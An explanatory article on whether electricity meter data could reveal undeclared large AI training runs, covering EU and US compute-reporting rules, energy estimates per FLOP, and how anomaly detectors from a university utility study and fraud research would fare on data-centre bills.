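# Finding undeclared AI training runs from electricity meter data

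## What would have to be found, and what an electricity meter records

The idea of looking for secret AI training in electricity data comes from AI governance, the study of how governments and companies might control artificial intelligence. Training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Those chips can use as much electricity as a town, and utilities already meter every large customer. Some laws now require developers to report their biggest training runs. If a developer didn't report one, somebody's meter would still record the electricity, and comparing that customer's use with that of similar customers might reveal the run. No government or utility has publicly said that it does this for AI, so whether it would work is an open question. The answer depends first on which runs developers should declare.

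### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a body of text, images or other data. A training run is one sustained period of this adjustment. The largest is usually pre-training, which builds the model's general abilities. Shorter stages of post-training then refine the model.

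The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models, the training total is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text the model trains on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses this rule to put Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more careful count was 6% higher.

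Regulators care about how much arithmetic goes into training a model, known as compute, mostly because the alternatives are worse. They want to know how capable, and so how dangerous, a model will be, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers can estimate compute before they start, and it tracks general capability reasonably well. Large amounts of it are also expensive, so a compute threshold leaves out small firms. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check hardware use without seeing a company's designs, which any electricity-based method relies on. They also acknowledge that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and that post-training can add a lot of skill for little compute. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops matching the level of capability it was meant to capture.

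### Who has to declare what

An undeclared training run is one that its developer did not report even though a law or agreement required it. As of December 2026, the term has a clear meaning in the European Union but a much less clear one in the United States.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company behind such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In practice, the company learns this before the model meets the condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, because they allocate their chips in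 advance, and that the notice can fall due before training ends. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines do not list the data centre's location or electricity account among the notice's contents.

The EU duty applies to any company that offers a model in the Union, wherever that company is based. This matters for enforcing the duty with meter data, because the chips may well be in Texas, where the Commission has no obvious claim on a utility's records. Erben and colleagues put the share of data centres outside Europe at around 75%. Under the guidelines' definition of a provider, the duty seems not to cover a model that its maker never offers in Europe, however large the training run.

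The threshold also counts cumulative compute, which covers more than one run. This includes fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, even the samples the developer throws away. A model could cross 10^25 FLOP through several jobs in several buildings over most of a year.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duty by fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody notified it of, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

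The 10^25 threshold may not last. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26. An internal Commission note, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but set energy reporting aside. The decision on energy reporting is unfortunate here, because standardised energy figures from developers would give an investigator something to compare with a meter reading.

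In the United States, the rules come from the states. California's frontier AI act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the final form of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these is a notice that a particular training run is under way.

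New York comes closest to requiring developers to declare training runs. Its RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Before doing any of those things, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, this statement covers the company's identity, contacts and ownership. A developer that had filed could therefore train in New York without telling the state about each run. Meter data could at most expose a large developer that had never filed.

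No federal statute requires a declaration. The closest requirement was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which told companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, along with its location. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws was still a draft in September 2026 (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). So the state duties could disappear before anyone has enforced them.

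### Lying about a run and hiding one

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a developer can break the EU rule. It can under-report, declaring the model but giving a compute figure below the threshold, or it can fail to declare the run at all.

Under-reporting is the easier of the two to check, because the developer has already reported a figure. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing that figure with other estimates, including one based on the energy used in training. They treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and therefore as evidence of a breach. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so this test would probably not catch a developer that under-reports its total by 40%.

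An undeclared run comes with no claim to check, so the investigator has to start from the computers. It helps to ask whether the authority knows about the building that houses them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding AI hardware and checking what known hardware is doing as separate goals with separate tools. Electricity data plays a quite different role in each.

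A hidden facility is a data centre whose existence or purpose the authority does not know. Its electricity account might be labelled "warehouse" or "light manufacturing", and an investigator can check whether its consumption fits that label. If an undeclared run takes place inside a known data centre, enormous consumption is expected, and the investigator has to work out what the power was used for. Comparing an account with similar ones therefore seems a natural way to find a hidden facility but rather awkward for a known data centre.

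Erben and colleagues list energy tracking, alongside satellite images and remote sensing, as a way to find undeclared clusters. They would use such monitoring only as a last resort against actors suspected of persistent fraud. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on spotting secret data centres.

### From FLOP to megawatt-hours

How much electricity is there to find? The Commission's guidelines give a formula for compute from hardware:

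C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the fraction of that peak the chips actually achieve. The energy for the same run is the number of chips times the duration times P, the power each chip draws with its share of everything around it. Divide one formula by the other and both the number of chips and the duration drop out:

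E = C × P ÷ (H × U)

A developer can use fewer chips for longer, or split the work between sites. To a first approximation, this changes the power drawn at any one moment but not the total energy used.

The Nvidia H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10^14, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 25 billion chip-seconds, or 7 million chip-hours. The chip draws up to 0.7 kW, and 1.3 kW per chip is a reasonable estimate including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, the run uses about 9,100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Completing it in 90 days would take about 3,250 chips and a steady 4.2 megawatts (MW), roughly the average draw of 3,500 American homes.

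The answer depends on the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and a common choice for data centres in 2026, peak at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same format. Each draws roughly 2.2 kW with overheads. This rounded figure is precise enough to show that Blackwell chips use about a third less electricity than H100s for the same computation.

| Training compute | Energy on H100s | Power over 90 days | Energy on Blackwell chips | Power over 90 days |
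|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,100 MWh | 4.2 MW | 6,100 MWh | 2.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 91,000 MWh | 42 MW | 61,000 MWh | 28 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 910,000 MWh | 420 MW | 610,000 MWh | 280 MW |

The table's figures are less precise than they look. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for utilisation. If the power per chip stays the same, that range alone puts the H100 figure for 10^25 FLOP anywhere from about 6,100 to 18,300 MWh. Training in 8-bit numbers also roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a Blackwell run in 8-bit might need only 3,000 MWh. The highest of these figures is about six times the lowest. Knowing exactly how much electricity a run used is therefore not enough to tell which side of a legal threshold it fell on, unless it was far above or far below.

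Llama 3.1 405B provides a rough check. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which would draw 21 MW at 1.3 kW each. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical for leading models.

These numbers are small compared with those for the largest sites. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, which by the same calculation would need 130 MW. Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters works out to almost exactly the same size. Sites planned for 2026 are several times bigger. Meta announced in 2025 that its Prometheus cluster in Ohio would reach 1,000 MW during 2026, and the developer Crusoe planned 1,200 MW for the campus it was building for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas.

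A one-gigawatt site could run about 450,000 Blackwell chips. If all of them worked on one job at 40% utilisation, they would pass the EU threshold in around six hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days. The site would use 720,000 MWh in a 30-day month, and a run at the EU threshold would account for less than 1% of that. A hot week could plausibly change the electricity used for cooling by as much. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 85% of the month's electricity, but the site would use about as much if it were used all month to answer users' questions.

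Training runs near the EU threshold are the easiest to hide because they do not need a frontier site. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 1.3 kW each, the chips would draw under 3 MW, which an ordinary industrial building could plausibly take from the grid.

### What the meter records

An electricity meter measures the energy a customer draws from the grid, in kilowatt-hours. It does not record how the customer uses that energy, or how much power the customer produces on its own side of the meter (on-site generation).

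Utilities organise these measurements by account, the unit they bill. An account need not match a building or a company. For example, a data centre that rents space to thirty firms may have a single account, in which case the measurements show only the firms' combined electricity use.

The coarsest record is billing data, which gives one consumption figure per account per billing period, usually a month. The 90-day H100 run at the EU threshold would add about 3,000 MWh to each of three monthly bills, but drawing twice the power for half the month would add the same amount. Bills for large customers often also show the month's peak demand, which helps a little in telling these cases apart. Smart meters provide much finer interval data, logging consumption every 15 to 60 minutes. At 15-minute intervals, a 30-day month has 2,880 readings, enough to show the day the run began and any long interruption.

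Monthly bills could help to prove that a developer missed the EU's notification deadline, but they would come too late to do much to prevent it. The two-week notification period starts when the developer knows that it will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues put that point about one to three weeks before the main pre-training begins, and the first bill that includes the run arrives after pre-training has begun.

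A single account's figures are hard to interpret alone, so analysts usually compare them with those of a peer group, a set of accounts expected to use electricity similarly, such as refrigerated warehouses of similar size in the same city. A detector then flags any account that differs too much from the rest of its group, and most of the technical work goes into setting that threshold.

The detector will flag some accounts where nothing is amiss, such as a data centre whose consumption doubled because it signed up a video-streaming company. These are false positives, and how much they matter depends on the base rate, the share of examined accounts that really hide what the investigator is looking for. Suppose a utility has 10,000 business accounts and three of them hide training runs, a base rate of 0.03%. A detector that catches all three and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will produce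 103 flags for inspectors to check, of which 100 are false.

The size of training runs could, in theory, help the utility reduce false flags. If only 200 of those 10,000 accounts draw enough power to host a run above the threshold, the utility can ignore the others, and the same detector produces about five flags, three of them real. However, the 1% false-positive rate may be hard to achieve for such large customers. A utility with thousands of shops and offices can learn what a normal one looks like, but it may have only a handful of customers at 30 MW, such as a steelworks, a hospital complex and a few data centres, and these are unlikely to resemble one another.

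## A university compares its utility accounts: two kinds of detector

The University of Connecticut has several hundred utility accounts, too many for its engineers to check every bill. Its Facilities Operations department asked the university's statisticians to help find accounts with abnormal energy use. *Anomaly Detection in Energy Usage Patterns* (Linder, Ravishanker and colleagues, 2021) describes what they built. The paper is useful here because it uses data no finer than monthly bills and runs both a model-free and a model-based detector on the same accounts.

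All the results below come from bills for natural gas, which students' apartments burn mainly for heating. The university's software also collects electricity and water records, and the arithmetic would be the same for electricity. The university was looking for broken equipment and waste in its own buildings, where nobody was trying to hide anything. That is easier than catching a customer who knows that somebody is watching.

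### Making the bills comparable

The data covered 245 accounts in 115 buildings, with monthly bills from February 2007 to December 2018, although many accounts started later. Before the analysis, Linder and colleagues dropped four accounts that seemed to have closed, one with too many gaps and two that they already knew to be extreme, which left 238. Leaving out the two extremes makes sense for a university that has already looked into them, but it means the researchers never tested the detectors on the most obvious cases. Another 39 accounts had a few missing months, which they filled with estimates.

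Raw bills are hard to compare because billing periods differ in length and buildings differ in size. Linder and colleagues therefore converted each bill to a 30-day month and divided it by floor area, splitting the area equally where several accounts shared a building. Their example is a building of 4,521 square feet with five accounts, or 904.2 square feet each. One of these accounts used 76 hundred cubic feet of gas in 32 days, so its adjusted use was

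30 × 76 ÷ (32 × 904.2) = 0.0788

hundred cubic feet per square foot.

They then adjusted for weather using degree days, which measure how far a day's average temperature is from 65°F. A day averaging 40°F counts as 25 heating degree days, and a day averaging 75°F counts as 10 cooling degree days. The researchers divided the account's gas use by the total of both kinds over the billing period.

This last step works well for heating but distorts the figures for gas that people burn whatever the weather, for hot water or cooking. If a water heater uses the same amount of gas in a mild month with 250 degree days and a cold month with 1,000, its adjusted use is four times higher in the mild month. This is probably part of the reason the adjusted figures for the student apartments peak in October or November, not in January. The same problem would affect any load that depends little on temperature,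 including most of the electricity that computers use.

The comparison also needs peer groups. The gas utility had already sorted the accounts into seven service types, which Linder and colleagues merged into small non-residential, medium to large non-residential, and residential. Their main example used a narrower group of 70 accounts in one student housing complex, each serving about 1,000 square feet. These accounts shared a landlord, weather and an academic calendar, which makes them close to an ideal peer group.

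### A band drawn from past years

The researchers' first detector was a simple band. For each calendar month, they pooled the 70 accounts' adjusted use over the previous two years and found the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. They flagged any account that fell outside those limits in the new year. If nothing had changed between years, about 5% of accounts, or three or four of the 70, would fall outside by chance each month.

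The band failed in the fiscal year that began in July 2017. Linder and colleagues counted 61 of the 70 accounts below it in July, 60 in August, 26 in September and 30 in October. Another 15 accounts were above it in September. The monthly counts for the whole year add up to 238 flags out of a possible 840, or 28%. The band had also performed badly in September 2015, when 39 accounts fell below it.

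An engineer can't do much with a list of 61 flagged accounts out of 70. When that many accounts drop together, the cause is almost certainly something they share, whereas the researchers had expected an account to leave the band for reasons particular to its building, such as new occupants. Linder and colleagues don't identify the shared cause, and conclude only that the past limits did not reflect the current year.

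The band also worked poorly when accounts differed in how much gas they normally used. Some accounts use more than their neighbours every year, and one of them used so much every October that it was difficult to compare with the rest. A rule based on the amount of gas will keep flagging such an account, even if the engineers have long known why its use is high.

### Shares of the year and Tukey's fences

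To deal with both problems, Linder and colleagues replaced each month's use with its share of the account's total for the fiscal year:

share in month m = use in month m ÷ use in all 12 months

An account that used a tenth of its gas in January has a January share of 0.10, regardless of its total. The researchers then compared the 70 shares for each month, using a rule that the statistician John Tukey devised for boxplots.

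The rule starts with the quartiles. A quarter of the accounts lie below the lower quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile, Q3. The distance between them is the interquartile range, or IQR. Tukey's fences for a moderate outlier are

Q1 − 1.5 × IQR and Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

and for a severe outlier the 1.5 becomes 3. The quartiles depend only on the middle of the group, so a few wild accounts can't widen the fences enough to hide themselves. With an average and a standard deviation, they could.

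Before applying the fences, Linder and colleagues converted each share p to its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Shares can't go below zero, and many are close to it, so their distribution is lopsided. The fences suit data that roughly follow a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve, and log-odds come closer to this than the shares do. In exactly normal data, about 0.7% of values fall outside the moderate fences and about one in 400,000 outside the severe ones. So even a "model-free" detector like this one involves a mild assumption about the data, although it can draw the fences without one.

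As an invented example, suppose the middle half of the accounts use between 10% and 14% of their gas in January. In log-odds, the quartiles are about −2.2 and −1.8, and the IQR is 0.4. The moderate fences are then at −2.8 and −1.2, or shares of about 6% and 23%. The rule would flag an apartment that used 4% of its gas in January.

In the fiscal year for which the band had produced 238 flags, the fences produced five, all from two accounts. Linder and colleagues credit the use of shares for this, but they also replaced a band based on previous years with fences based on the same year's accounts. If almost every apartment uses less gas in July, its July share falls too. Fences based on the current year move down with the group, but limits based on earlier years would probably still have failed, even with shares.

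Shares have drawbacks too. An apartment that burned twice as much gas as its neighbours every month would have ordinary shares, so the detector misses a difference that lasts all year. The shares must also add up to one, so a very high October lowers the shares of the other eleven months even if nothing unusual happened in them. And the university can't calculate July's share until it has June's bill, so it could take eleven months to flag a fault in July.

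### A model of each account's year

The second detector compares each account with its own past and tests whether the new year's data differ from that past by more than chance would explain.

Let y be the list of an account's 12 monthly log-odds in one year. The model assumes that

y = β + ε, where ε ~ N(0, Σ)

Here β is the account's usual profile, with one number for each month, and ε is that year's random departure from it. The departures follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, a 12-by-12 table of how much each month varies and how strongly each pair of months varies together. Each account has its own β, which the researchers estimate by averaging that account's past years. All the accounts share one Σ, because five years of data from a single account are far too few to estimate it. Pooling 70 accounts over five years gave them 350 yearly profiles.

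The test then compares two explanations for the new year of data. Either the account's profile is still β, or it has changed to Cβ, where C multiplies each month's log-odds by a number that the analyst chooses beforehand. A multiplier above one means a fall in the month's share when that share is below a half, because its log-odds are negative. For example, an even monthly share of 8.3% has log-odds of −2.4, and multiplying by 1.5 gives −3.6, which is a share of 2.7%.

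The likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits. It is the probability density of the new data if the profile has changed, divided by the density if it hasn't. Write d for the account's actual departure from its normal profile, y − β, and a for the change that the analyst is looking for, Cβ − β. The logarithm of the ratio works out as

log T = aᵀΣ⁻¹d − ½ aᵀΣ⁻¹a

The first term is large when the actual departure resembles the one the analyst is looking for. The matrix Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, gives less weight to months that normally vary a lot. Subtracting the value expected for an unchanged account and dividing by the standard deviation gives a score:

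Z = |aᵀΣ⁻¹d| ÷ √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

If the account is unchanged, Z behaves like the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. In the simplest case, where the analyst is interested in one month and the months vary independently, Z is the number of standard deviations by which that month's log-odds differ from their usual value.

The analyst doesn't have to specify the overall size of the change in advance, although Linder and colleagues list having to do so as a drawback. The size cancels out in their formula for Z, because making a twice as large doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The analyst does have to specify which months change, and by how much relative to one another. That is still a burden, since a fault in November calls for a different test from a fault in February.

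Testing 70 accounts at once creates another problem. For a single account, an unchanged profile gives a Z above 1.96 only 5% of the time. Among 70 independent accounts, the chance that at least one exceeds 1.96 is 97%, so the university would get a false positive almost every year. The researchers therefore look at the largest Z in the group. For N accounts that are all unchanged, the probability that the largest stays below z is

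P(largest Z < z) = [2Φ(z) − 1]^N

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Setting this to 95% for 70 accounts gives a threshold of about 3.38. The formula assumes that the accounts vary independently, which is doubtful for neighbours on one campus. After the summer of 2017, it is hard to believe that their gas use does not sometimes shift together.

The calculation so far treats β and Σ as known, but the researchers have only a few years of data from which to estimate them. To account for this uncertainty, they simulate many years in which nothing is wrong. For each simulated year, they draw many values of β and Σ that are plausible given the past data, and repeat the test with each draw. This shows how often a normal year passes the test. They then do the same with the real year. If it passes much less often than the simulated years, they conclude that something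 is abnormal and name the account with the largest Z.

An inequality in the printed algorithm seems to be reversed. The algorithm counts the draws in which some account crosses the threshold and raises the alarm if that count is unusually low. The description above assumes the researchers meant to count the draws in which no account crosses the threshold. Even with that correction, the procedure flags only one account a year, so a second abnormal account would not be flagged.

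### One laundry dryer and one open case

The two accounts that the fences picked out were quite different. Every year, Account 1 had high use in October and low use from December to April. The researchers found that it was the only account in the complex that the utility classed as "non-residential small general service". According to a note in the university's records, this was because the account supplied gas to a laundry dryer.

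The weather adjustment may have made the dryer look more unusual than it was. If a dryer runs about as much in October as in January, dividing each month's gas by its degree days gives October a high share and the winter months low shares, because October has far fewer degree days. The dryer was flagged for its low winter months. This was a false positive because nothing was wrong with the dryer, but the detector had correctly found an account that did not belong in its peer group, using only the pattern of its bills. An authority looking for a hidden facility would be doing much the same thing, but it would probably not find a note explaining why the account was unusual.

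Account 2 had behaved like its neighbours until 2017–18, when its November use was very low. Linder and colleagues thought this one might be a real anomaly and left it for Facilities Operations to investigate. They don't report what the engineers found, so only one of the two flags has a published explanation, which is innocent.

The model-based detector would have treated these accounts differently. The dryer's normal profile, β, already included its October peak, because the model estimated β from the dryer's own past. The dryer followed its usual pattern in 2017–18, so its departure d was close to zero, and no choice of C would have produced a high score. The other 69 accounts affect the test only through Σ, which describes how much years vary. The model contains no average profile for the group, so it treats an account that has always differed from its peers as normal.

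Account 2 suited the model much better. Its log-odds for November were more than 1.5 times their usual value. The account with the largest such ratios overall had all its big changes in June, July and August, when it burned very little gas. Log-odds exaggerate changes in small shares. If a month's share falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the log-odds change by a factor of about 1.4, even though hardly any gas is involved. Linder and colleagues suggested limiting the test to the winter months and looking for changes by a factor of around 1.5.

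The researchers concluded that the model-free rule needed fewer assumptions and caught a wider range of abnormal behaviour. That seems right for these data, but the evidence is thin. It consists of plots of four accounts, two of which they chose because the model-free rule had already flagged them. They criticise earlier work for ignoring false positives and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real anomaly), but don't measure either for their own detectors. They could have done so by adding artificial faults to normal accounts and counting how many each detector found.

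The weakness is also specific to this model, since a different one could include a group profile and test each account against it. The fences, in turn, will miss an account that departs sharply from its own past but stays within the spread of its neighbours, which this model could catch. The two comparisons can also be combined. *Artificial Intelligence based Anomaly Detection of Energy Consumption in Buildings* (2020), a review of the field, describes a scheme that first scores each user against their own past and then adjusts the score using their neighbours' consumption.

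### When no peer group is available

Unlike the apartments, some accounts had no obvious peer group. One was the only account with the service type "seasonal – commercial". Linder and colleagues therefore tried forming groups from the usage data. They described each of 233 accounts by its 24 monthly shares over two fiscal years. The distance between two accounts was the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their shares, so accounts with similar seasonal patterns were close together.

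The researchers grouped the accounts using Ward's method, which starts with each account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. To decide when to stop merging, they used the silhouette criterion, which compares an account's average distance to the members of its own cluster with its average distance to those of the nearest other cluster. The best number of clusters is the one for which accounts are, on average, closest to their own cluster relative to the nearest other one.

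The results were mostly sensible. Although the method didn't use addresses, it put 20 of the 21 accounts from one apartment complex in the same cluster and kept all 12 accounts from another building together. But even the student housing complex from the main example, a near-ideal peer group, contained two seasonal patterns. The method put 23 of its accounts in one cluster and grouped the other 46 with all 11 accounts from a different complex.

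Clustering was less useful for the accounts that needed it most. Three non-residential accounts each ended up in a cluster of their own, and the researchers combined them into an eighth group. These accounts have only their dissimilarity to other accounts in common, so comparing them with one another is almost meaningless. A cluster can also form around an anomaly, so several accounts with the same fault could be compared with one another and all look normal.

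Linder and colleagues let engineers correct the software's groups, for example by removing the dryer from the apartments. Flags appear on a dashboard, where engineers can dismiss them after inspecting a building. According to UConn, the project started in 2016 with one statistics professor and two graduate assistants, and by 2022 it had involved four professors, ten doctoral assistants and others. Some of the same researchers also published a new monitoring procedure for the gas data that year.

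### Card fraud and electricity theft

In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) explain that fraud detectors compare what they observe with what they expect, and that the expectation can come from an account's own past or from its peers. They had described peer group analysis the year before. Because statistics alone can seldom show that somebody committed fraud, they treat an unusual account as a reason to investigate. They also warn that criminals change their methods once they learn how a detector works.

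In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) applied peer group analysis to card fraud, choosing each account's peers by past behaviour. They took about 4,000 busy card accounts with no fraud in the first three months of the data and described each by its average payment, number of transactions and variety of shops used. They then looked for accounts that had behaved similarly to each one. In the fourth month, when fraud occurred on 6% of the accounts, they measured every day how far each account's behaviour had moved from that of 100 of its peers.

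Weston and colleagues also ran the test with all other accounts as the peer group, to check whether they were only finding accounts that were unusual in the whole population. They concluded that peer groups could reveal frauds that did not stand out in the whole population. For example, a customer who normally spends little may start spending an average amount, which is ordinary among all customers but unusual among that customer's peers. The researchers acknowledged that the method does not suit every account, because some have no close peers. Fraud within a peer group can also widen the group's spread and hide the account under examination, so they left out the quarter of the peers that had moved furthest from their own peer groups.

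Feather, Thottan and colleagues at Bell Labs found something similar for electricity in *Using Clustering Mechanisms for Defining Consumer Energy Services* (2013). They combined smart-meter data with household surveys and tax records, sorted customers into clusters and looked for outliers in each. On average, half of these outliers would not have been outliers in the overall population, so the choice of peer group can change half of the list that an investigator receives. The finding does not show that the new names are better ones. They aimed to offer customers energy audits, for which a mistaken flag does little harm.

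Much more research exists on electricity theft. Utilities use the term "non-technical losses" for energy they supply but can't bill for, to distinguish it from the energy that wires and transformers lose as heat. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (Blazakis and Stavrakakis, 2019) lists the usual ways of finding thieves, of which machine-learning classifiers are the most popular. These classifiers learn from past cases of theft, but confirmed cases are rare and inspectors sometimes record the wrong result. Studies are also difficult to compare. Blazakis and Stavrakakis did not have suitable long-term records from their local utility, so they tested their own method on simulated customers.

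Research on electricity theft is only partly useful for finding undeclared training runs. A thief usually makes the meter read too low, and a utility can sometimes discover this by comparing the power entering a line with the total on its customers' meters. An AI developer that pays its bills leaves no such gap, because its meter is accurate. The most applicable method from that research is comparing one customer's bills with those of similar customers.

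In 2008, Biscarri, Monedero and colleagues tried this with bills from the Spanish utility Endesa in *A Data Mining Method Based on the Variability of the Customer Consumption*. Unlike the Connecticut researchers, they report what inspectors found. They began with 105 households in one town that had the same power contract and six bills each for the year. From each bill, they subtracted the average for all the households in that period, and then the household's own average difference from the others. This left the household's unusual movement over the year. They flagged households where this movement was nearly twice the average or more.

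They applied the same rule to 4,047 customers in the lodging trade in Andalusia, after dividing them into 18 groups by yearly consumption.

| Stage | Households | Lodging businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the sample | 105 | 4,047 |
| Outliers | 9 | 440 |
| Left after a check of other records | 6 | 35 |
| Inspected | 2 | 15 |
| Confirmed as anomalous | 1 | 8 |

About half of the inspections found something, which Biscarri and colleagues present as a success. That is a good rate for inspectors, but it is only partly due to the statistical rule. The rule flagged 11% of the lodging businesses. The researchers then discarded those with unreliable readings, recent contract changes or very low consumption, and Endesa's staff chose which of the remaining 35 to visit. Nobody inspected the other 425 outliers, so the rule's false-positive rate is unknown. The number of cases it missed is also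 unknown, because nobody inspected a sample of the businesses it classed as normal.

Most of this research concerns homes and small businesses, partly because most of the available data comes from them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* that many power companies hesitate to release customers' readings because of privacy and security concerns. They list ten open datasets and describe only one as covering non-residential buildings. That dataset covers 507 buildings, most of them on university campuses.

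## The same detectors applied to a data centre's bills

Linder and colleagues built their detectors for heating bills, and nobody seems to have published a trial of them on data centres. The arithmetic uses only twelve numbers per account, so an invented example can give a fair idea of how such a trial would turn out.

### Three invented accounts

This hypothetical example uses three accounts from a peer group of data centres that receive monthly electricity bills, over a year of twelve 30-day months. Account A draws a steady 30 MW for nine months and 70 MW for the other three, when it hosts a training run. Account B draws 70 MW all year. Account C is a new site that fills up with servers at an even pace, adding about 5.8 MW a month until it reaches 70 MW in the twelfth. The bills need no weather adjustment.

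The other accounts in the group are steady, with monthly shares close to a twelfth, or 0.083. Suppose the quartiles are 0.080 and 0.087 in every month. In log-odds these are −2.44 and −2.35, and the interquartile range is about 0.092. Adding three times that range to the upper quartile gives −2.08, so the severe upper fence is at a share of 0.111. The severe lower fence is at 0.062, and the moderate fences are at 0.070 and 0.099.

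| Account | Energy over the year | Monthly shares | Months above the severe upper fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 345,600 MWh | 0.146 in three months, 0.0625 in the rest | The three busy months |
| B | 604,800 MWh | 0.083 | None |
| C | 327,600 MWh | Rising from 0.013 to 0.154 | The ninth to the twelfth |

The fences flag A's three busy months, as an investigator would want, but they also flag the other nine, less strongly. The run lowers the share of each of those nine months to 0.0625, which is below the moderate lower fence and just above the severe one. Someone who saw only the flags might wonder whether A had been partly shut down for most of the year.

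A's run stands out because it is large compared with the site. An extra 15 MW for three months would have stayed just inside the severe fence. On H100s, that much electricity would power about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. A run at the threshold would add 4.2 MW and bring the busy months' share to 0.092, inside even the moderate fence. If A did the same amount of training more slowly, over six months at 50 MW, the busy months' share would be 0.104, which is outside the moderate fence but inside the severe one.

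B passes in every month, even if it trained models continuously all year. At 9,100 MWh per 10^25 FLOP, its electricity would be enough for about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, or 66 times the threshold.

Because shares ignore the level of consumption, B looks the same as a cupboard of servers that nobody ever switches off. That suited the university, but the level is the main clue for somebody looking for AI chips. To find small hidden clusters, Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, relies on the average load and the load factor (the average load divided by the peak). A large customer's bill often contains both figures, but converting the bill to shares discards them.

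C has the opposite problem. The severe fence flags its last four months although the site only grew, and its first four months fall below the severe lower fence for the same reason. If C then stays at 70 MW, its shares settle at 0.083 and it passes from the second year on, just as B does. The fences would therefore flag a new AI site while it was filling up and stop flagging it once it was full and able to train the largest models. False positives of this kind could be common, since Erben and colleagues cite 31 confirmed computing clusters under construction for 2025 alone.

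### A against its own past

The university's second detector compares an account with its own earlier years. Suppose A had drawn a steady 30 MW for five years, which makes its normal log-odds −2.40 in every month. During the training run they are −1.77, and the ratio of new to normal is

−1.77 ÷ −2.40 = 0.74

The cut-off of 1.5 that Linder and colleagues suggested would therefore miss A, because the log-odds are negative and a ratio above one means a fall. Looking for falls was reasonable for an apartment whose heating had apparently stopped in November, but an investigator who copied the cut-off would find data centres that had almost shut down. Adding a matching cut-off for rises, at 1 ÷ 1.5 or 0.67, would still miss A, which would have to draw about 92 MW during the run to reach it.

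The formal test does better, because its score, Z, treats rises and falls alike. A's busy months are 0.63 above normal in log-odds, and its quiet months are 0.31 below. Assume for simplicity that the months vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the analyst tests for an equal change in exactly the right three months. Then

Z = 3 × 0.63 ÷ (0.1 × √3) = 10.9

With 20 accounts in the group, a threshold of about 3.0 keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, so the test catches A easily.

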